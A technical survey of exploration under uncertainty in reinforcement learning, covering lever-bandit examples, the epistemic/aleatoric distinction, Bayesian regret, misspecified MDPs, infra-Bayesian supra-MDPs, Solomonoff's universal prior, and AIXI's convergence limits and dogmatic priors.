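A player has two pulls left and a choice of two levers. The left lever always pays 0.55 coins. The right lever pays one coin or nothing. The player doesn't know how often it pays and treats every chance of paying between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so the probability of a coin on its first pull is 0.5. If only one pull were left, the player should choose the left lever, whether the 0.5 is objective or subjective.

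With two pulls, the meaning matters. Suppose the 0.5 is a fixed chance that the player knows. Then two pulls of the left lever are worth 1.10 coins, and any plan that includes the right lever is worth at most 0.55 + 0.5 = 1.05. But if the 0.5 is an average over unknown biases, a coin from the right lever raises it to 2/3 and a blank lowers it to 1/3. The player can try the right lever first, stay with it after a coin, and switch to the left lever after a blank. This plan is worth

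0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 1.108,

which is slightly more than 1.10. With three pulls the advantage grows, to 1.725 against 1.65.

Trying the right lever costs the player 0.05 coins on the first pull, but half the time it leads to a gain of 2/3 − 0.55 on the second, for an expected gain of about 0.058 coins. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that an agent should explore when the expected benefit of resolving its uncertainty exceeds the expected loss from exploring.

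A history-based model already contains the information the player needs. In it, the right lever's probability of giving a coin is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after a coin and 1/3 after a blank. A planner that looks two steps ahead with these probabilities will find the better plan, which it can't find with a model that stores only the number 0.5.

The planner doesn't have to know which of its probabilities are chances, because the best plan depends on how those probabilities will change with what the agent sees. Suppose the right lever works like the urn that gains a ball of whatever colour comes out. Its probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3 are then all chances, and a player who knows this should still try it first. Conversely, if a player thinks the results follow a fixed list and considers every list equally likely, their credence will stay at 0.5 whatever they see. That player should choose the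 left lever twice, although no chance is involved.

Many agents still plan with the single number. Ma and Lee (2025) explain in *EUBRL* that exact planning in a Bayes-adaptive process usually takes too much computation, so a common shortcut is to hold the agent's belief fixed while it plans and update it only afterwards. In the lever example, such an agent would choose the left lever, learn nothing about the right one, and plan with 0.5 forever.

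Ma and Lee give the agent a separate reason to explore. They replace the expected reward r of each action by

(1 − U) r + U E,

where E measures the agent's uncertainty about the action's effects and rewards, and U is E divided by its largest possible value. When the agent knows little about an action, it values the action mainly for the information. As it learns more, the reward takes over.

### Curiosity and noise

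A bonus for uncertainty can fail badly if it rewards uncertainty that the agent can't reduce. Some agents receive a bonus for prediction errors, on the theory that errors are largest in places the agent hasn't explored. If such an agent finds a television showing static, it may watch forever, because it never learns to predict the next picture.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) tested a remedy in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*. Their network predicts both the next observation and how noisy it will be, and the agent's bonus is the prediction error minus the expected noise. In small grid worlds where the agent could switch on a noisy television, agents with the ordinary bonus explored very little, while those with the corrected bonus explored much more.

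In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reward the agent for improving its predictions rather than for prediction error. One network predicts the next observation, and a second predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The agent's bonus is this predicted error minus the first network's current error. TV static gives no lasting bonus because the predictions don't keep improving.

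In one experiment, an agent drives a car in a valley. The agent's score is the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that it reaches. The noisy version adds an action that freezes the car and replaces its readings with random numbers.

| Source of the bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Errors about things the agent can affect | 91% | 13% |
| Disagreement among several networks | 91% | 61% |
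| Errors minus expected noise | 33% | 13% |
| Improvement in predictions | 77% | 67% |

The first method in the table ignores noise that the agent has no influence over, but here the agent's own action switches the noise on. Rewarding improvement worked best with noise, though several other methods did better when there was no noise. The results are averages of only five runs, and some vary a lot between runs.

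As with sticky actions, a seed presumably determined these random numbers, but the agents had no realistic way to work out the seed, so they could not reduce their uncertainty about the numbers. To explore well, an agent has to know what it can learn, and it may be unable to learn some things even though they are not left to chance.

### Reducible by which data?

Researchers usually call uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it, and aleatoric otherwise. Lu and colleagues instead call it aleatoric if it would remain for a designer who knew the true environment. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that these two tests can classify the same uncertainty in opposite ways.

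Young's example also uses levers, with a hidden switch that is equally likely to be up or down. The right lever always gives a reward if the switch is up and never does if it is down. The left lever gives a reward half the time either way. An agent that pulls only the left lever can collect data forever and still be completely uncertain about the right one. Knowing the switch's position would remove this uncertainty, so all of it is epistemic by Lu and colleagues' test. By the other test, none of it is epistemic because more data from the left lever won't reduce it, even though one pull of the right lever would remove it.

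Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how the data is gathered, and divides uncertainty into three kinds: aleatoric, reducible by more of the same data, and reducible only by data from somewhere else. In reinforcement learning the agent's policy determines which data it gets, so changing the policy can make uncertainty reducible. Even uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce can persist in practice. If only one pull in a thousand goes to the right lever, the agent will probably learn nothing about that lever from a hundred pulls.

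Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty is also hard to measure. A popular method is to train several networks and use their disagreement as the estimate. Young proves that under some training conditions the disagreement falls to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same, and that under others it reflects the networks' random starting weights. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning makes estimation harder, because an agent learns partly from its own estimates and its data change as its behaviour changes.

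Some authors doubt that there is a single distinction to measure. Suppose an agent has ruled out every hypothesis about a lever except "always pays" and "never pays". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if that term means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but low if it means the number of hypotheses that remain. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, shows that both definitions are in use and that they conflict even in simple cases.

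Others accept the distinction but treat it as relative to a model. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), uncertainty about a coin toss changes from aleatoric to epistemic once the model includes the coin's physical state, much as uncertainty about a Tetris piece does once the model includes the seed. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that aleatoric uncertainty therefore mixes noise that a richer model could explain with randomness built into the underlying theory, and only the latter is chance in Lewis's sense. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) suggests that researchers always state what they allow to change, such as the amount of data, computation or model capacity.

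The relative version of the distinction seems good enough for exploration, because an agent needs to know what its available actions could teach it and what it would have to give up to find out. An ideal planner with a full history-based model doesn't need the distinction, because the value of learning is already part of the value of each plan. The distinction matters for agents that can't plan that well and need an exploration bonus as a substitute.

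### When the state is visible but the rules are not

An agent may observe the full state of its environment and still not know which environment it is in, as a player may see everything on the table without knowing the rules of the game. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this uncertainty makes a fully observed environment partially observed for the learner.

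In one thought experiment, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos, the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should peek, even though reading the map correctly would be better in every zoo.

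In one experiment, an agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name it. The agent loses one point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. The picture determines the answer, so the best policy in the true environment is to give that answer every time. The neural-network agent DQN learned to give one answer per picture, and it repeated that answer indefinitely when it was wrong. Agents that tried another answer after a mistake did better on new pictures.

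Suppose the agent is 70% confident that a picture shows a shirt and 30% confident that it shows a coat, and the game stops after 100 guesses. Always guessing "shirt" has an expected score of −30. Guessing "shirt" and then "coat" has an expected score of −0.3. An agent without memory should guess randomly, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.7 and 0.3, for an expected score of about −0.9. The answer stays the same throughout the game, so 0.7 and 0.3 can't be the chances that each guess is right. An agent that treated them that way would see no reason to change its answer after a mistake.

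Ghosh and colleagues formalized this as an "epistemic POMDP", a partially observable decision process in which the hidden state includes the identity of the environment. At the start of each episode, the process draws an environment from the agent's posterior beliefs. If the prior is right, a policy's expected reward in this process equals its expected reward in the real, unknown environment. To approximate this process, they trained four policies on overlapping samples of game levels and penalized them for disagreeing. On new levels, the combined policy clearly beat a standard method in three of four games and matched it in the fourth.

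Later work applied the idea to agents that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) treats this kind of learning as an epistemic POMDP because the record covers only some states and actions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compares it with meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks drawn from a distribution. The mathematics is similar, but here there is only one environment, and the distribution describes only the agent's ignorance of it. Meta-learning methods therefore need changes before they can be used for this problem.

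*Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies the idea to language models that reason through a problem. In its example, four answers are equally likely. A policy that can't react to feedback finds the right one with probability 1/4, while a policy that tries a different answer after each failure always finds it. The gap can grow exponentially with the number of steps needed to reach an answer.

### Regret and mistakes that last

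The regret of a policy π is its shortfall from V*(μ), the expected reward of the best policy for the true environment μ:

Reg(π, μ) = V*(μ) − V(π, μ).

Bayesian regret, which Dong and colleagues call expected regret, is the average over the hypotheses, weighted by a prior:

Σ w(ν) Reg(π, ν).

In the example with two pulls, suppose the right lever actually pays with chance 0.9. The regret is then 0.70 coins for always pulling the left lever and 0.035 for trying the right one first. If the chance is 0.2, the regrets are 0 and 0.42, so neither plan is better in every environment. The Bayesian regret, which averages regret over the uniform prior, is 0.203 for always pulling the left lever and 0.194 for trying the right one first. Ranking policies by Bayesian regret gives the same order as ranking them by expected reward under the same prior, because V* doesn't depend on the policy being ranked.

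A player with many pulls can keep the average regret per pull low whatever the bias is, since a few dozen trials of the right lever barely affect the average over a long life. Hutter's example of heaven and hell shows how this can fail. The agent goes left or right once. One direction leads to heaven, where it gets full reward forever, and the other to hell, where it never gets any reward. The two possible environments differ only in which direction leads to heaven.

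Let full reward over a lifetime count as 1. If an agent goes left with probability q, its regret is 1 − q in the environment where left leads to heaven and q in the environment where right does. The two always add up to 1, so no policy has low regret in both, however patient the agent is. Hell is a trap, a state that leaves the agent with a substantial loss it can never make up. An agent with a credence of 0.6 that right leads to heaven should go right. Its Bayesian regret is then 0.4, though its actual regret will be 0 if right leads to heaven and 1 if left does.

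Now suppose that nothing settles in advance which way leads to heaven, and that going right leads there with a chance of 0.6 and going left with a chance of 0.4. The agent's predictions and best choice are the same as before, but going right is now the best policy for the true environment, so the regret is zero. Regret therefore depends on how the probabilities divide into chance and ignorance, even when the predictions don't. A reliable map would be worth up to 0.4 of a lifetime's reward to the agent if the outcome were already settled, but no map could help if it were still open.

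Definitions of regret also differ in how they treat traps. At each step, Ma and Lee compare the agent's policy with the best policy from the agent's current state. Once the agent is in hell, even the best policy can do no better, so the regret from then on is zero. This definition lets them prove that total regret grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps, even in environments with traps, but the result doesn't mean that the agent avoids the traps.

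### When every hypothesis is wrong

Bayesian regret averages over the agent's hypotheses, all of which may be false. Esponda and Pouzo (2016) study this case in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*. They define a subjective Markov decision process as an ordinary decision process with a true transition function p, together with the set of transition functions p_θ that the agent considers possible. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, but p need not be in the set.

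For example, suppose the right lever pays one coin with chance 0.8 if the player did not pull it on the previous step, and with chance 0.4 otherwise. The left lever always pays 0.3. The player assumes that the right lever has a fixed chance θ of paying. If they pull it every time, they get a coin on 40% of pulls, conclude that θ is 0.4, and keep pulling it because 0.4 is more than 0.3. Alternating between the levers would earn (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55 per step. The player's forecasts are accurate for every pull they make, so they can't detect the mistake from their record of pulls.

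Esponda and Pouzo call such a stable situation a Berk–Nash equilibrium. It consists of a policy and the long-run shares m(s, a) of time that the agent spends on each state and action when it follows that policy in the true environment. There must also be a belief over θ that meets two conditions. The policy must be optimal if the transition function is the average of the p_θ under that belief, and the belief may give weight only to values of θ that minimize

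Σ m(s, a) Σ p(s′ | s, a) log [p(s′ | s, a) / p_θ(s′ | s, a)].

The outer sum runs over states and actions. The inner sum runs over next states and is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because of the weights m, a hypothesis has to fit only the states and actions the agent visits. An agent forced to alternate between the levers would conclude that θ is 0.8, and one that chose at random each time would settle on 0.6, although no pull has a 0.6 chance of giving a coin.

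The definition uses both kinds of probability, because the agent chooses by its credences and the true p determines what it sees. An outside observer who knows both can work out which behaviour the agent could settle into. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker doesn't realize that layoffs are more common when jobs are scarce, so the worker becomes too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages that are too low.

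An equilibrium can also rest on a lack of data. A player who believes θ is below 0.3 will never pull the right lever, and so will never find out otherwise. Esponda and Pouzo define a stricter kind of equilibrium that has to survive some experimentation. They also show that the equilibrium describes the long-run behaviour of a sufficiently impatient agent, but for a patient agent they need the further condition that it sees nothing left to learn. Without that condition, a policy that is best for an agent with fixed beliefs may not be best for one that expects to update them.

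Misspecification is sometimes harmless. In *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, Aniruddha Ghosh (2025) describes a learner who wrongly assumes that the noise in a process follows a bell curve, but still learns the right value for how strongly each step depends on the last. He also derives an upper limit on how much long-run reward an agent can lose by having the wrong set of models.

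Finding these equilibria is hard because a small change in belief can reverse a policy. At θ = 0.29 the player never pulls the right lever, and at 0.31 they always do. Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, add a reward for randomness so that the policy shifts gradually as θ changes. An inner calculation then finds the best policy for each model, and an outer one finds the model that best fits the data produced by that policy. The paper also gives a method for learning while acting, which gradually narrows the range of candidate models. Because the added reward changes the problem, the resulting equilibria only approximate those of the original.

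### Replacing the transition function with a set

A more radical response to misspecification is to stop assigning a single probability to every transition. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Kosoy explains that if the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected reward will be at least this worst-case value.

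Filan asks what would be lost by averaging over the set. Kosoy replies that this would bring back the usual Bayesian problem, in which a mistake about one part of the world can spoil learning about another. Suppose an agent sees a series of bits. The even-numbered bits are 1 with probability 0.6, and the odd-numbered bits with probability 0.1. Hypothesis A puts these probabilities at 0.6 and 0.5, and hypothesis B puts them at 0.5 and 0.3. The agent will favour B, which is much closer on the odd bits, and so it will mispredict the even bits even though A had them right. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can give 0.6 for the even bits and make no prediction about the odd ones, so the odd bits don't count against it.

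For decision processes, the result is a supra-MDP, in which each state and action has a set T(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state. With a finite horizon, the agent can plan backwards from the last step:

V(s) = maxₐ min_q Σ q(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + V′(s′)],

where q ranges over T(s, a), r is the reward, and V′ is the value one step later. It is as if an opponent picked the distribution after seeing the agent's action. The opponent may pick differently each time the agent returns to a state, so the hypothesis covers environments that depend on the whole history.

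The supra-MDP offers a way to handle merged states without choosing weights. For the merged state m behind the two doors, it allows the probability of reaching the goal to be anything from 0 to 1. Any reward that a policy is guaranteed in the supra-MDP is also guaranteed in the full environment. For "go" in m, however, the guaranteed probability of success is zero.

Caution can also reduce earnings. For the lever that needs rest, the player could adopt the true hypothesis that the chance of a coin is always between 0.4 and 0.8. In the worst case the right lever pays 0.4 per pull, so the player pulls it every time and earns 0.4, no better than the player with the wrong model. In the earlier choice between a sure 0.55 and a lever of unknown bias, a player with a single set containing every bias would never try the unknown lever, because in the worst case it never pays. Under a uniform prior,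 a player who learned the bias would earn about 0.65 per pull in the long run, about 0.10 more than the sure option. An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid some of this loss by holding several narrower sets as rival hypotheses and learning which fit.

Learning efficiently is also harder with sets. For supra-MDPs that restart after a fixed number of steps, regret provably need only grow with the square root of the number of episodes, but no one knows whether a fast algorithm can achieve this. A known fast algorithm has a regret bound that grows with the two-thirds power, which over a million episodes is a factor of 10,000 instead of 1,000. Regret here means the shortfall from the best worst-case reward, so even an agent with no regret may do much worse than one that knew the true transition function.

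## The universal prior and its convergence to the true environment

The surest way to avoid misspecification is to include as many hypotheses as possible. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every computable way of producing a sequence of data. He proved that the prior's predictions approach those of the true environment, which connects a credence to something that looks like a chance. AIXI uses this prior, but the guarantee is much weaker for an agent that acts than for one that only observes.

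### Two definitions of the same prior

The first definition uses a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer U that can run any program. It reads bits from one tape and writes bits to another, and it can't erase what it has written. Someone fills the input tape by tossing a fair coin. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x. A particular program p of ℓ(p) bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

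ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every p for which the output of U begins with x.

Each program counts only up to the bit at which it finishes outputting x. Every program that outputs x contributes, and shorter programs contribute more.

The second definition is a weighted average of hypotheses:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. The sum runs over all lower semicomputable hypotheses, which are those whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, ever more closely, even if nobody can tell how close it has come. According to Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, Solomonoff himself averaged only ordinary probability distributions. Leonid Levin later admitted semimeasures, whose probabilities for the next bit may add up to less than one, so that the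 mixture would itself be lower semicomputable.

An example shows how the two definitions are related. Suppose five particular bits instruct the machine to copy the rest of its input to its output. For the machine to output a given ten-bit string this way, the coin tosses must produce those five bits and then the string itself, which happens with probability 2^(−5) × 2^(−10). The first factor is a weight for the hypothesis that the data come from a fair coin, and the second is the probability of the string on that hypothesis. In this way, a prior over deterministic programs can also cover stochastic environments.

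Researchers had long known that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter then proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) that every prior of the first kind is exactly a mixture of the second kind for some choice of weights, and vice versa. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that universal mixtures of such priors belong to the same class, so another layer of averaging produces no new kind of prior.

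The name "universal prior" can refer to either the weights or the mixture. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses "Solomonoff prior" for both, though it suggests in a footnote that "Solomonoff mixture" might be a better name for the mixture. Here, w denotes the weights and ξ the mixture.

### AIXI

For an agent, each hypothesis has to give the probability of percepts given actions, and the mixture becomes

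ξ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) = Σ w(ν) ν(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ).

AIXI is the agent that always takes the action with the highest expected total reward under this mixture. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice at step k of a lifetime of m steps in one line:

aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The last sum covers every program q that would output the percepts e₁…eₘ if given the actions a₁…aₘ. It gives the weight of one possible future, and the bracket gives the reward in that future. The other sums average over the percepts the agent might receive, and each "max" picks the best action given what the agent would have seen by then. No computer can compute this exactly, and Hutter describes AIXI as a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm.

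### Four probabilities in one formula

A small example separates the probabilities at work. Take only two hypotheses about a sequence of bits: "always 1", with weight 2^(−10), and a fair coin, with weight 2^(−5). The fair coin starts out 32 times as credible. Ten 1s in a row then arrive. They have probability 1 under "always 1" and 2^(−10) under the fair coin, so the products are 2^(−10) and 2^(−15), and the odds are now 32 to 1 in favour of "always 1". The probability that the next bit is 1 is

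(32/33) × 1 + (1/33) × 1/2 ≈ 0.985.

If a 0 arrives instead, "always 1" is finished, and the prediction is 1/2 from then on.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| μ | The environment that really produces the bits | One of the two hypotheses, but the predictor doesn't know which |
| ν | One hypothesis, which gives a probability to each sequence | 1 or 2^(−10) for ten 1s |
| w | The weight of a hypothesis before any data | 2^(−10) and 2^(−5) |
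| ξ | The weighted average, which supplies the predictions | About 0.985 for another 1 |

In the 2003 survey, Hutter calls the probabilities of μ objective and those of ξ subjective. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), he adds that one may read w(ν) as the prior belief in ν. The probabilities within a hypothesis ν are conditional on ν being true. If the bits come from a fair coin, the 1/2 in that hypothesis is a chance, just as the 0.95 is a chance if the lever machine is loose.

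In the 2007 paper, Hutter also uses "objective" in another sense. He calls a prior objective if it follows from rational principles that everyone without relevant extra knowledge should ideally adopt, and subjective if it reflects one agent's personal experience. The universal weights are meant to be objective in this sense, but they are still degrees of belief, and the 0.985 is still not a chance.

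### Solomonoff's theorem

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the true environment μ is computable, then

Σₜ E[(ξ(0 | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(0 | x₁…xₜ₋₁))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ),

up to an additive constant. The bracket is the gap between the two predictions for the next bit, and E is the average over the sequences that μ might produce, weighted by their probability under μ. The sum runs over infinitely many steps, yet it is finite. If the shortest description of μ has 100 bits, the total is at most about 35. A gap of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of steps with a gap that large is at most about 3,500. The theorem doesn't determine when those steps occur.

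The proof is short. The mixture is a sum that includes the term w(μ) μ(x), and none of the other terms is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) μ(x) for every string x. The true environment can therefore never give the data more than 1/w(μ) times the probability that the mixture gives them. Taking logarithms and averaging over μ, we find that the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ξ from μ, over a sequence of any length, is at most

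ln(1/w(μ)) = K(μ) ln 2.

This divergence is also the sum of the expected divergences at the individual steps. For a single bit, the divergence is at least twice the squared gap. Dividing by two gives Solomonoff's bound.

The same argument applies to the two-hypothesis example. The weights, rescaled to sum to one, are 1/33 for "always 1" and 32/33 for the fair coin. If every bit is 1, the squared gaps sum to at most ½ ln 33, or about 1.75. The actual total is about 1.03, nearly all of it from the first seven predictions.

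Since the expected sum is finite, the gap shrinks to zero with μ-probability 1. A finite expectation still allows some sequences to have an enormous total gap, but *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) proves that such sequences are very unlikely. For a closely related measure of the gap, the probability that the total exceeds ln(1/w(μ)) by 10 or more is below 1%.

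Good predictions also lead to good decisions, as long as the decisions don't affect the data. If a forecaster who knows μ makes 10,000 errors on average over a long stretch, and K(μ) is 100 bits, a bound in Hutter's survey implies that a forecaster who uses ξ makes at most about 1,800 more.

### How much the choice of machine matters for prediction

Program length depends on the programming language, so the weights depend on the machine U. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this problem with the example of a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the first bit of a code separates vegetables from fruit and a second bit separates apples from oranges, random bits give the carrot probability 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. A code with one symbol per item gives each item probability 1/3.

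The choice of universal machine has a limited effect on prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs if they begin with a suitable translation program, or compiler. If the compiler is 300 bits long, K(μ) grows by at most 300, and the bound on the total squared gap grows by at most about 104. That may be a lot in practice, but it's a fixed amount, and the predictions still converge. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes a related result that any two universal priors, rescaled to be ordinary probability distributions, almost surely come to agree about the whole future of the sequence.

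### What the true environment can be in a deterministic world

The theorem requires μ to be computable, because otherwise K(μ) isn't finite. It doesn't require μ to represent objective probabilities. Hutter allowed, in the remark about two ways to read μ, that the world might be deterministic and μ might only describe someone's information about it.

In a deterministic world, μ can be chosen to assign probability one to the sequence that actually occurs. If some program can generate that sequence, the theorem applies, and the probability that ξ gives to each actual bit approaches one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that this probability differs from one by less than 1/t at step t, for all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

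Alternatively, μ could represent a person's incomplete information. The theorem still holds, but the average in it is now an expectation under that person's credences. It implies that the person will be certain that the predictions of ξ will approach their own, but not that their credences fit the world.

The simulated lever shows that the two candidates can conflict. A designer who doesn't know the seed may describe the lever as independent pulls with probability 0.9, but the program with its seed is also a computable environment, and the mixture ξ can't converge to both. It converges to the program because ξ gives positive weight to every computable sequence, whereas the designer's distribution gives probability zero to any particular infinite sequence. So ξ doesn't settle at 0.9, although the designer was certain it would.

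Convergence may be slow. Suppose the generator and seed take 500 more bits to describe than the plain 0.9 rule. Each pull shifts the weight toward the correct program by about 0.47 bits on average, so the program needs roughly 1,100 pulls to reach the same weight as the rule. Until then, ξ will predict much as if the lever had a chance of 0.9. An ideal predictor can therefore begin with probabilities that look like chances, and later observations can show that they were due to ignorance.

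### Why noise costs no more as ignorance

Real data usually contain noise that no short program can reproduce. Hutter assumes that the complexity of an agent's percepts grows in proportion to their number, while the rules behind them, which μ describes, stay simple. This seems to favour chance over determinism, because a deterministic model must contain every noisy bit, while a probabilistic one needs only a short instruction to toss a fair coin.

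But the noise counts against the believer in chance too, through a low probability for the data rather than a low prior weight. With the five-bit copying instruction from earlier, the fair-coin hypothesis has prior weight 2^(−5) and gives a record of 1,000 random bits probability 2^(−1000), so the product is 2^(−1005). The determinist's program is 1,005 bits long, since it contains the same instruction followed by the record itself. It has prior weight 2^(−1005) and predicts the record with certainty, so the product is the same.

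Both sides also give the next bit probability 1/2, just as the two players made the same predictions while disagreeing about whether a list inside the lever machine settled every result. The bound doesn't grow with the noise because it compares ξ's predictions with μ's, and a predictor who knew μ couldn't foresee the noise either.

### Convergence on individual random sequences

"With μ-probability 1" allows exceptions, as long as their total probability under μ is zero. One might hope that the only exceptions are sequences that plainly don't look like samples from μ. Martin-Löf randomness is the standard way to define what it means to look like a sample. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every effective statistical test, such as having the right frequencies. Equivalently, there is a constant c such that, for every n, ξ gives the sequence's first n bits at most c times the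 probability that μ gives them.

The literature once contained a proof that ξ converges to μ on all such sequences. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), another of Hutter's papers, reports that researchers "quite unexpectedly" found a gap in it. Hutter and Muchnik showed that the gap can't be closed, because there is a universal semimeasure whose predictions fail to converge to 1/2 on a sequence that is random with respect to a fair coin.

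The sequence is constructed using a universal semimeasure M. At each step n, the next bit is 1 if M gives the string so far, followed by a 0, a probability above 2^(−n), and 0 otherwise. This rule keeps the probability M gives to every initial string of length n at or below 2^(−n), its probability under a fair coin, so the sequence counts as random. Yet the bits depend on M in a regular way, which can disturb the predictions indefinitely.

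Hutter and Muchnik proved that some universal semimeasures fail to converge on at least one Martin-Löf random sequence. Lattimore and Hutter extended the result to every universal mixture, whatever its weights. They leave open whether some universal semimeasure that is not a mixture converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences. Universal mixtures do converge on all sequences that meet the stricter standard of 2-randomness. Hutter and Muchnik also describe a lower semicomputable predictor that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but it isn't universal.

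These exceptions hardly matter in practice, since no program can generate the troublesome sequence and a fair coin has probability zero of producing it. But they show that we can't replace "with μ-probability 1" by "on every sequence that passes the tests for μ", so the meaning of the guarantee depends on the meaning of μ. The guarantee means that failure has zero chance if μ is a chance, and that the holder of μ is certain of success, like the designer of the simulated lever, if μ is a credence.

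### Convergence covers only the actions taken

The convergence proof applies to an agent almost unchanged. The actions appear in every formula as conditions, and Hutter calls them "pure spectators". With μ-probability 1, the difference between ξ(e | h, a) and μ(e | h, a) converges to zero along the history that actually occurs.

That history contains only one action per step, so a player who always pulls the left lever never finds out what the right lever would have paid. A weather forecaster, by contrast, finds out whether it rained even after predicting sun. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. Hutter also writes that the bound on extra errors can have no counterpart for active agents, as the choice between heaven and hell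 shows.

An agent's initial beliefs may therefore affect its model permanently. In passive prediction, the agent's credences become almost indistinguishable from the objective chances after enough data, but the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes of an action it avoids can remain credences that depend on the prior.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter show how bad this can get. They take any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and a small number ε, with rewards between 0 and 1. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, the reward is 0 forever. The new mixture is

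ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

This is still a universal mixture, because every hypothesis in ξ keeps some weight. But an agent that uses it will follow π as long as ξ gives that policy an expected reward above ε.

With ε = 0.01, the agent's credence in ν is 1/1.01, or about 99%. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so no observation can change this credence. If it departs from π, it gets no reward if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is at most 0.0099. Following π has an expected reward above 0.01, so the agent keeps following π. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because the fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

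For example, let π be the policy of always pulling the left lever, which pays one coin on a tenth of pulls, while the right lever always pays. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π will pull the left lever as long as it expects more than 0.01 coins per pull. Its forecasts for the left lever will become very accurate. A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI fail at predicting bits for a reward. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI does too, and random guessing would do better. This can't happen if the agent cares only about the next reward, because it is then "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it".

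Replacing ξ with ξ′ makes the agent lose nine-tenths of its possible reward, but ξ′ predicts almost as well as ξ. Each hypothesis keeps at least 1/200 of its old weight, so for a sequence of bits, Solomonoff's bound on the squared gaps between predicted and true probabilities rises by at most ½ ln 200, or about 2.6.

For agents with a finite lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior". The machine that defines this prior reads m random bits before each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions. The percepts then don't depend on what the agent does, so every policy has the same expected value and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

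### No neutral machine

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, and the one behind the indifference prior has no programs of m bits or fewer. But it's hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to require short compilers between the chosen machine and a reference machine. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run the original machine's programs, and the compiler in the other direction is not much longer than descriptions of the original machine, π and ε. The proposal also requires choosing a reference machine, which raises the same problem again. Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by looking for a stable distribution over machines that simulate each other, and proved that no such distribution exists.

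The choice of universal mixture also affects the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which scores a policy by its expected reward under that mixture. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same mixture as the measure. Leike and Hutter prove that a suitable dogmatic prior brings AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. AIXI can also score badly with its prior unchanged. If the measure gives nearly all its weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, AIXI scores almost 0 and the best policies score almost 1. For every computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a universal mixture under which it scores close to the maximum.

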